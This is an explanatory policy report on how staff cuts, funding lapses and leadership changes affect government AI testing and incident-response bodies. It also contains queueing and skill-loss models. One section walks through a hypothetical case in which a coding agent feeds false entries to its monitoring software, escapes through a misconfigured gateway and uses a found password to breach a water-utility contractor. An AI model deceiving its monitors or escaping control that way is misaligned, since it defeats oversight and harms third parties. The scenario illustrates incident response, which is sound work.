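# Keeping government AI safety and incident-response bodies working after sudden staff cuts

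## What do these bodies do, and how can they lose staff?

Governments rely on a small number of expert bodies to test advanced AI models and respond when AI systems cause harm. Most of these arrangements are new. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models for dangerous abilities and faults and advise on the results. Regulators, state emergency offices and cyber agencies have since taken on parts of the work, usually alongside older duties. Some of these teams are so small that one round of layoffs, a missed budget deadline or a director's departure can stop part of their work. How much of the work stops depends on the task and on how the staff leave.

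### The bodies

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The centre has no permanent director. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 but resigned three months later, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press,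 2026) put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

That counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers give both institutes access to models under voluntary agreements, and neither institute can compel a company to provide access.

The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. The Commission can fine a maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Office.

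In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers and members of the public can file them confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Illinois and New York have similar laws.

Cyber agencies also deal with AI-related breaches, because an AI agent's break-in to a company's servers is also an ordinary cyber breach. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself.) The main civilian cyber agency in the United States is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It too has an acting director, Nick Andersen. In *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, Geller (2026) reported on a memo of 2 November in which Andersen put national cyber defence and the security of key infrastructure among the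 agency's top priorities.

### Four kinds of work

AI safety institutes are best known for testing models before release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The centre's current task list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks and adds a search for hidden backdoors in foreign systems. Agents take more work to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods checked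 only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who does not read every step can miss a huge mistake along the way.

Setting standards means writing the methods and procedures that others follow, in the US mostly by choice. The federal AI Action Plan gave NIST, including CAISI, the job of bringing AI into the standards for incident response (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, NIST workshop, May 2026). One result is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. It contains ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents act outside their instructions. Standards work can usually wait a few weeks, which is rarely true of a test tied to a release date.

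Enforcing rules takes legal power and lawyers. The Commission has that legal power, unlike CAISSI. In California, Cal OES receives the reports, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

The fourth task, incident response, involves receiving a report of harm or a breach, establishing what happened, limiting the damage and warning others. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes reporting, a one-way notice to an authority after the event, from response, the real-time work of containment and repair. The Forum cautioned governments against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond. Response requires staff on call, which a law requiring reports does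 not itself provide.

### One incident, from report to warning

Suppose a large Californian developer leaves a coding agent running overnight in a test environment. The agent feeds false entries to the software that monitors it and gets out through a misconfigured network gateway. It then uses a password it found on the way to enter the servers of a company that schedules maintenance for water utilities. An engineer notices on Saturday morning. This example uses the actual rules and guidance as of November 2026.

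The developer's on-call engineers handle the first hours of an incident. The federal practices that National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises call for shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. They also call for keeping the evidence: the logs, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the actions that the controls rejected. What the government can find out later depends heavily on what the engineers saved.

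Then comes the report. California's law gives the developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, asks for only four things:

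- the date
- the reasons the incident qualifies
- a short and plain description
- whether the incident involved internal use of the model

So the state office first needs a duty officer who can read a one-paragraph report at a weekend and judge how urgent it is. It also needs a lawyer to judge whether the incident meets the legal threshold. A loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, though advocates want a lower bar that would cover this year's hackings by AI agents (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The hypothetical case probably qualifies on other grounds, since the agent deceived its developer to get round the controls. The lawyer must also decide what the office may share, because the report was made in confidence.

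At the federal level, private companies' reports to CISA are largely voluntary for now. A rule that would require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The federal practices also invite developers to inform CAISSI and a new centre at the NSA. One event may therefore be reported to four bodies, and each needs someone who knows whom to contact at the other three.

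Next, someone has to classify the event. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of that but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent reads. The agencies count the agent's resulting actions as instructed, and investigators should look for a human attacker. Telling these cases apart takes an AI evaluation specialist who can read long records of an agent's steps and a forensic analyst who can trace the intrusion on the victim's machines. They may not be able to reproduce the event, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* takes this point from NIST's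 report on the May workshop.

Meanwhile, to limit the damage, CISA's responders contact the maintenance company and, through someone who knows the water sector, the company's clients. An agent can reach many connected services, so isolating one computer may not be enough, and a technician has to find and revoke every credential the agent touched. A liaison officer stays in contact with the developer. California cannot currently order the developer to switch off the model. Recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would give the state that power in an emergency and widen the list of reportable incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but they are not law.

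The last step is to issue a warning. A threat analyst at CISA compares the case with others. The agency's new reporting form, available since 9 November, uses a shared vocabulary of attack techniques so that analysts can spot links between incidents that look unrelated. A technical writer then turns the finding into advice that a water utility can act on, and a senior official approves it. California's annual publication, which starts in 2027, will contain only anonymised totals, so it can't be expected to provide such warnings.

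The government side has about ten roles, from duty officer to senior official. In a small body, one person may hold several of them, and some roles may have no deputy.

### How people leave

A body can lose such people in at least eight ways. The table follows the rules and practice of the US federal government, where the largest recent cuts took place.

| Form | What happens | Notice | Who decides who goes |
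|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of probationary employees | The agency dismisses recently hired or promoted staff, who have weaker protection | No minimum period; it can be the same day | Management |
| Reduction in force | The agency abolishes positions under a formal layoff procedure | Normally 60 days in writing, 30 with special approval | Management picks the positions; a ranking picks the people |
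| Deferred resignation | Employees agree to leave and receive pay until a later date | The offer sets the dates; the one of January 2025 gave about two weeks to decide and pay until the end of September | The employees, though management can exempt some jobs |
| Hiring freeze | The agency cannot replace those who leave | None | Nobody; chance and the job market do |
| Funding lapse | Approved money runs out and most staff go home until it returns | The deadline is public, but staff may learn only on the day whether it will pass without a budget | Management, within legal limits on which work may continue |
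| Reassignment | Staff move to another office or task | Often short; at least 15 days for senior executives | Management |
| Lapsed contract | Outside specialists, software or computing power disappear | The end date is in the contract, but the government can usually end it earlier | Management picks the contract, not the people |
| Removal of leaders | A superior dismisses a director, or forces a resignation | None for most political appointees; more for career officials | The superior |

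A reduction in force ranks employees by type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance ratings. An employee whose position is cut can sometimes displace a lower-ranked colleague. These rules guard against favouritism, but they also mean a manager cannot simply keep the one person who knows how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. If that person has to leave, they have weeks to hand over their work. When probationary staff are dismissed, managers can in principle choose whom to keep, unless an order from above covers the whole group, but there may be no time for a handover. AI teams are vulnerable to these dismissals because many of their specialists are recent hires.

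Deferred resignation lets employees choose whether to leave, and those with good offers elsewhere are probably the most willing to accept. In AI, these are often the people a government most needs to keep.

Reassignment is the hardest form of staff loss to see from outside, because nobody loses a job. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would still work on AI for the government, so a count of federal employees would not change. Whether the centre loses their labour depends on what they do there. Removing a leader can be just as hard to see in staff totals, and it can happen faster. One CAISI director took the post in April 2026 and lost it within days.

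### Headcount, capacity and mandate

A body's headcount is the number of people it employs. Its capacity is the amount, quality and speed of the work it can deliver. Its mandate is the tasks that a law or a superior's instruction gives it. News reports of cuts usually give headcount, which is a poor guide to capacity or mandate.

The gap between headcount and capacity is widest in a funding lapse, when everyone remains an employee and every legal duty stands, yet most work stops. A lapsed contract can have a similar but smaller effect if it leaves a full team of testers without the computing power to run the model they are meant to test. Capacity can hold up while headcount falls, at least for a time, if the people who leave did work that the body can drop or another agency can take over. A legislature can also stretch existing staff by adding duties. California's November recommendations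 would add incident types and a shutdown power, which would give the same people more to do unless new staff came with them.

Mandates differ in how firmly they are fixed. CAISSI's tasks come from a statement by the Commerce Secretary. The task list on NIST's page in November 2026 is almost word for word the one the U.S. Department of Commerce published in 2025, apart from "SI" in place of "AI", so the mandate has outlasted a change of name and several changes of director. But a secretary can also withdraw the list, even if the centre is fully staffed. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

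By contrast, a statute requires Cal OES to keep a channel open for incident reports, and only another law can remove that duty. But if every employee who understood AI left, the channel could keep accepting reports with nobody able to tell which were urgent.

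## What has happened to government AI safety staff since 2025?

Since 2025 the US institute has lost directors and published less, and these changes have been far more visible than its loss of testers. Reporters expected a mass dismissal of its technical staff in early 2025, but it did not happen. Other people left with less publicity, and there seems to be no official count of them.

| Date | Change at the US institute or its parent agency | Kind of loss |
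|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, director of AISI, leaves | Leadership |
| March 2025 | NIST dismisses 73 probationary employees | People, but no technical staff |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department turns AISI into CAISI | A change of mandate; testing continues |
| October 2025 | NIST lays off fewer than 40 people during a funding lapse | People, in other programmes |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the director's post within days; Chris Fall replaces him | Leadership |
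| June 2026 | Administration officials tell CAISI to stop publishing evaluations | Public output |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns | Leadership |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to take over three senior officials of the centre, by now called CAISSI | Leadership, and possibly people |

### Staff numbers at NIST

Axios reported in February 2025, citing unnamed sources, that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises US semiconductor research and manufacturing. Axios described AISI as "gutted", although the dismissals had not yet begun.

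The forecast was plausible because the administration was targeting probationary employees, and AISI was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees at the time, so the plan would have cut about one in seven.

The March dismissals were much smaller. Axios reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, including 42 in the CHIPS offices. None of the 73 were technical staff. Axios did not say where the other 31 worked, so AISI may have lost some administrators, but its testers kept their jobs.

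By May, though, NIST had lost almost as many people as the February forecast predicted. A NIST budget presentation put the reduction at about 420 employees, through deferred resignation, early retirement, buyouts and the cuts to probationary staff. If the probationary cuts were the 73 that Axios counted, about 350 people accepted an offer to leave. The forecast was therefore wrong about how people would leave, and it may also have been wrong about who would leave, since managers have little say over which employees take a buyout.

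NIST continued to lose staff. Kevin Stine, the head of its Information Technology Laboratory, said in remarks that CyberScoop reported in 2026 that NIST had shed more than 700 positions since January 2025. His laboratory had lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. The laboratory is separate from the AI centre, but the two are supposed to work together to help industry write voluntary standards. The laboratory's losses have probably slowed that work, even if the centre's team has stayed the same size.

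During the funding lapse of October 2025, sources told Axios that layoffs at the Commerce Department threatened its work on AI. However, Axios' *Scoop* of that month counted fewer than 40 layoffs at NIST, in two programmes that help manufacturers and other businesses and that the president had already proposed to abolish. It mentioned no layoffs at CAISI. A filing from the White House budget office put layoffs across the department at about 600, while a Commerce official put them at about 440 and could not explain the difference. A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs. The damage to AI policy was clearer at the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control agency, which lost people who dealt with Silicon Valley and answered companies' compliance questions.

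### Who left the institute

The best-documented departure from AISI in early 2025 was that of its director, Kelly, who announced it about two weeks before the layoff reports. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent director when someone needed to argue over which jobs to protect. In her farewell message, Kelly wrote that no other group in the US government could match AISI's technical skill. She had an interest in praising the institute she had led, but outsiders have since made similar judgements.

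Information about the rest of the senior team is incomplete. Cooper (2024), in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*, listed five appointments from April 2024. Among them was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who became head of AI safety, responsible for evaluating models for national security risks. He still held the post in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which ranked the centre's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Mara Quintero Campbell became chief of staff in 2024, but slides by NIST (2026) list Andrew Kane in that role by March 2026.

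This is some evidence that the technical side kept its most senior figure while people around him joined and left, but it is not enough to estimate a turnover rate. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that the centre "has experienced departures", but gave no number.

### AI specialists inside older regulators

Elsewhere in the government, the February 2025 dismissals did include people who worked on AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale, including those that use AI to read scans or flag disease. It dismissed reviewers of AI devices along with other probationary staff, but began calling people back within days. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, lost staff from the small office that handles automated vehicles. The office was created only in 2023, so a cut aimed at recent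 hires was bound to affect it heavily.

Neither agency exists to regulate AI, and a national total of "AI safety staff" would probably leave these people out. But a missing FDA reviewer can delay a decision about a particular device, whereas a missing AISI tester affects a voluntary evaluation. The FDA's quick reversal suggests that nobody had checked which jobs the agency needed before the notices went out. Recalling staff fixes that mistake only if they agree to return, and Axios noted in March 2025 that technical staff might not want to, because private employers had plenty of work for them.

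### From AISI to CAISI

Critics of the February plan had argued against eliminating the institute. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Meyer that eliminating it would not make US companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said it would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted the world to follow American standards.

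In June 2025 Lutnick kept the institute but changed its name and purpose because, he said, officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The U.S. Department of Commerce told the renamed institute, CAISI, to focus on "demonstrable risks" and to represent the United States abroad against regulation that it considered burdensome. Britain had also narrowed its own institute's remit when it renamed it in February 2025, dropping work on bias and disinformation.

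CAISI continued to test models. In September 2025 it published a study of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In November it published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. In May 2026 it published a second study of DeepSeek models and announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in effect in a renegotiated form. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp turn away from the White House's earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails.

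Judging by its output, the centre appeared to be functioning in its first eleven months under the new name. But all of these published evaluations were of Chinese models, with American models used mainly for comparison. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and the public saw only a small part of what it had learned about American systems. Staff losses could have slowed that unpublished work without anyone outside noticing.

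### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he lasted four days. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork when the department picked Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

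Other reports say Burns was dismissed for political reasons. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. At the time, the company was in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military supply chain. The two accounts are compatible, because "a different direction" does not rule out any motive. The claim that Burns was asked to resign because of his work for Anthropic rests on unnamed sources, but the department has not offered another explanation.

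Whatever the motive, the episode narrows the field for the next director. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them. If a past job at a disfavoured company can end an appointment in its first week, some good candidates will presumably not apply. (Pay and conflict-of-interest rules narrow the field further.)

Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was already reviewing candidates. According to Axios' *Scoop* of July 2026, the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by early November.

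The reason for Fall's departure is less clear than press and congressional summaries suggest. An August letter to Lutnick from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, said public reporting showed that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026). The reports it cited do not establish that Fall was ousted. One, from the Wall Street Journal, dates from June, and another, from Transformer, describes Fall as still in charge. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief to leave in about a year but named only Burns before him. The other is presumably Kelly, who had left 17 months earlier.

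Losing a director did not stop the testers straight away. Moonshot released a new model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, and the American and British institutes published a joint assessment of it on 23 July, three days after Fall's resignation. A small team with a settled method can evidently finish a job without a permanent head. A director matters more for winning money, recruiting people and getting other officials to act on the results, where the effects of a vacancy take longer to appear.

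CAISI lacked that influence in June 2026, according to Transformer. That month the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, made Anthropic close its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign users, Straight Arrow News reported. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. But presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to shape the decision, and Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on it. CAISI also played only a marginal part in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although it had the expertise and did the work in both cases.

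### The halt in publication

In early June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while they carried out a new executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June. The Journal's sources named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the report. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, invites companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. It also directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring the models' cyber abilities.

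The reported reason was officials' worry that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That worry has some merit, because a detailed account of what a model can break into is useful to attackers as well as defenders. But some administration officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

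The halt drew objections from both parties. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as far as possible. He argued that businesses could use the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's systems to avoid unsafe models, and that outside researchers could build on its methods.

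In his letter of 13 August, Khanna made the narrower complaint that CAISI had stopped publishing anything on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The administration's own AI Action Plan told CAISI to study this question and publish the results "as appropriate". That wording lets officials withhold results, but the security argument for doing so is weak here, because knowing that a chatbot avoids certain political topics gives little help to a hacker.

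The halt was never complete. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on NIST's website six weeks after the Journal's report, and the institutes updated it on 12 August. In a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, with 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20 cases. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of these attacks.

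The two institutes called the results preliminary and relied on a small set of tests. But the assessment is good evidence that CAISI could still evaluate models after the publication order and the loss of its director. It also suggests that officials could allow publication when it suited them. The assessment again covered a Chinese model, and the partner was a foreign institute that could have published without American permission.

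It is harder to establish what happened to CAISI's unpublished testing. Two sources told Transformer in July that the centre was carrying on with evaluations and research as before. But Transformer also looked at the documents describing OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models, in which the companies credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Weaker capacity at CAISI could explain the difference, and so could a preference for reporting flaws to developers in confidence. The publication halt makes it difficult to tell which explanation is right, and it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the centre's work becomes slower or thinner.

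The halt also covered basic facts about the centre's work. In May, the government removed details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website soon after CAISI announced them. Transformer found no explanation for the removal. The cooperation seems to have continued. When Fall resigned in July, Quartz (2026) still listed all three companies among the developers whose unreleased models the centre tested.

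### Closer to the White House

CAISI became CAISSI some time between mid-August and mid-October 2026, but the change in who directs its staff mattered more. A senior Commerce official told the technology news site The Information, whose report CNA relayed, that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before October. That would have been around April, the month Burns arrived and left. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would answer to the same two men. In November, Associated Press sources said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

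A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The events of June lend this some support, because the centre had tested models but others decided what to do about them. Supporters of the change also told the Associated Press that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

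Critics worry that an evaluator who answers to the president's staff may come under pressure to soften a result that embarrasses a favoured company or to sharpen one about a company out of favour. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter so that it could make decisions in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There is no public example of an altered finding, but the treatment of Burns makes the concern about favoured and disfavoured companies plausible, and outsiders would find it hard to detect such pressure without published evaluations.

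The evidence for the new reporting line comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. The administration says it wants to check companies' claims. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested independent auditors as one possibility. Neither Kupor nor the White House has explained what part CAISSI would play.

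### Money and staff compared with Britain and the EU

The centre's position has improved only in its funding, and that from a low base. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026) asking for more. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which Transformer estimates brings its total for the year to about $15 million.

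For fiscal 2027 the administration requested an extra $17 million for AI at NIST, partly to expand CAISI, according to a NIST budget presentation (2026). This suggests that it is not trying to close CAISI, even though the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14%. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and draft legislation would authorise $100 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, has argued that proper capacity would cost about as much as one F-35A fighter jet.

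UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's funding including the loan, which implies a similar figure of a little under $90 million.

The evidence on staff numbers is much weaker. Transformer reported that UK AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI, and veda.ng, a personal website, reported that UK AISI's homepage gives a figure of more than 100 technical staff. If both sources refer to the same kind of employee, CAISI has perhaps a few dozen. That estimate is inferred from two unofficial sources and doesn't show whether CAISI has grown or shrunk since 2025.

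The British institute, UK AISI, has also had a period without a permanent director. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Yet it was still publishing in July 2026, with results on the cyber abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lack of a permanent director therefore cannot by itself explain why its American counterpart is not publishing. UK AISI has a larger team and has not been ordered to stop publishing. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and the American body now reportedly has direct access to its head of government too. An institute can therefore work closely with political leaders and still publish, if they allow it.

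The EU AI Office is harder to compare with CAISI and UK AISI. The European Commission has said the Office has more than 125 staff, but that number includes lawyers, policy officers and people who promote the use of AI, so it is a poor guide to how many can test a model. The Office's funding is part of larger Commission budgets. Its staff also have enforcement work, which the other two bodies do not.

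## Why can capacity fall faster than headcount?

A body that loses a tenth of its staff can lose much more than a tenth of its capacity. Delays grow steeply once a team has little time to spare, and one departure can remove a skill that nobody else has. The people with the best outside offers may leave first, while those who stay spend time on handovers and training. It is simple to calculate how large these effects could be, but harder to measure them in real agencies. Most studies of public services find that staff upheaval does some harm, but the harm is usually modest, and some organisations have lost many experienced people without doing worse.

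### Queues

Suppose eight incident reports a month reach an office that can close ten. The office has a fifth of its time to spare, but a queue still forms because reports arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, the mean time from a report's arrival to its completion is

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) = 1 ÷ (10 − 8) = half a month.

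If the office loses 15% of its capacity, it can close 8.5 reports a month, and the mean time rises to 1 ÷ (8.5 − 8), or two months. After a 20% cut, it can close only 8 reports a month, the same number that arrive. The office then lacks the spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so there is no stable waiting time and the backlog tends to keep growing.

| Cut in capacity | Reports the office can close each month | Mean time to completion | Mean number of open reports | Reports that take more than a month |
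|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Half a month | 4 | 14% |
| 10% | 9 | 1 month | 8 | 37% |
| 15% | 8.5 | 2 months | 16 | 61% |
| 20% | 8 | No stable value | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

In the long run, the office closes eight reports a month in each of the first three rows, because it cannot close more than it receives. The monthly count would therefore stay the same after a 15% cut, even though each report took four times as long to close.

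A delayed test at an AI safety institute can come too late to matter. Under the executive order of June 2026, testers may have no more than 30 days with a model before its release. If the eight cases were models waiting for evaluation, the share missing a one-month deadline would rise from about one in seven before the cut to about three in five after it.

The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that the time each one takes varies widely around a constant average. It also assumes that a single team handles cases one at a time, in order of arrival, and that nobody withdraws a case. Real incident offices break most of these assumptions. One flaw in widely used software can produce dozens of reports in a day, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. Waits are shorter than predicted when cases are routine and take similar amounts of time. An office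 can also handle urgent reports first, which shortens the wait for those reports but lengthens it for the others.

The effect is smaller when staff work in parallel. If ten investigators each close one report a month, a report takes an average of about 1.2 months to close with all ten and about 1.65 months after one leaves. But if two leave, the office reaches the same limit as before.

The formula also describes a long-run average. A queue this close to its limit takes years to reach that average, so delays build up gradually and can look tolerable in the first months after a cut. Staff may hide the problem for longer by working overtime or checking less carefully.

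### Skills that only one person has

The queue model treats staff as interchangeable, which specialists are not. Suppose a third of a body's staff leave at random. If only one person has a particular skill, the body loses it with probability 1/3. If two people have it, both must leave, and the probability is about 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. With three people it is about 1/27. (These figures are approximate because the number of leavers is fixed. If exactly four people leave a team of twelve, the chance that two particular people both go is 1/11.)

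Few bodies depend on just one skill. If a body has twelve skills, each held by a different person with a 2/3 chance of staying, the chance of losing none is 2/3 to the twelfth power, or less than 1%. On average, it loses four. If no two skills share a holder, adding a second holder for every skill raises the chance of losing none to about 24%, and adding a third raises it to about 64%. A small team cannot afford that many people, so each person has to cover several skills. The average number of skills lost stays the same, but the losses come in clusters because one departure weakens several skills at once. Senior staff often cover the most skills, which is one reason to look separately at senior departures such as those at FEMA, the US disaster agency.

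Losing one skill can also leave the remaining staff with almost nothing to do on an incident, even though they still count toward headcount. The hypothetical break-in at the water utilities' maintenance company needed about ten roles, most of which depended on someone else's work. If nobody can read the agent's records, the technical writer has no finding to turn into advice and the senior official has nothing to approve.

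Departures are rarely random. A manager free to choose who leaves could keep anyone whose skill nobody else has, which would improve these odds. But *Collective turnover*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 159 studies, found evidence that turnover is contagious. If the only two people who can test a model for biological risks work side by side, one may follow the other out, so having a second person gives less protection than the figure of 1/9 implies.

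### Who chooses to leave

Employees, rather than managers, mostly decided who left the US government in 2025. Nearly 378,000 people left 22 large agencies that year, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Columbia Gorge News reported that 83% of them retired or resigned voluntarily, including about 129,000 who took the deferred resignation offer. Some presumably resigned because they expected to lose their jobs anyway, and others because they had good offers elsewhere.

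Good evidence from Swedish companies shows that the most able people can leave first. *Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021) linked company records to the reasoning and character tests that Swedish men used to take before military service. As a company approached bankruptcy, the workers with the highest scores were 65% more likely to leave than the average worker, and the company did not hire enough similar people to replace them.

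These workers seem to have left by choice. Swedish law requires all but the smallest companies to lay off their newest employees first, and the high scorers left before their turn would have come. To test whether financial trouble caused the departures, Baghai and colleagues also looked at exporters after sudden currency movements had made their goods more expensive abroad. High scorers were more likely to leave exporters with heavy debts, which were now at risk of bankruptcy, than exporters with little debt. Companies in financial distress also receive fewer applications, and from weaker candidates, according to earlier work by Brown and Matsa that Baghai and colleagues cite.

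Unlike a failing company, a government agency will probably still exist next year, and many of its staff stay for the mission or the pension. In ordinary times, better workers are also more likely to stay. *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (1987) pooled 24 studies of 7,717 people and found a correlation of −0.28 between performance and leaving, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The question is whether a sudden cut reverses this tendency.

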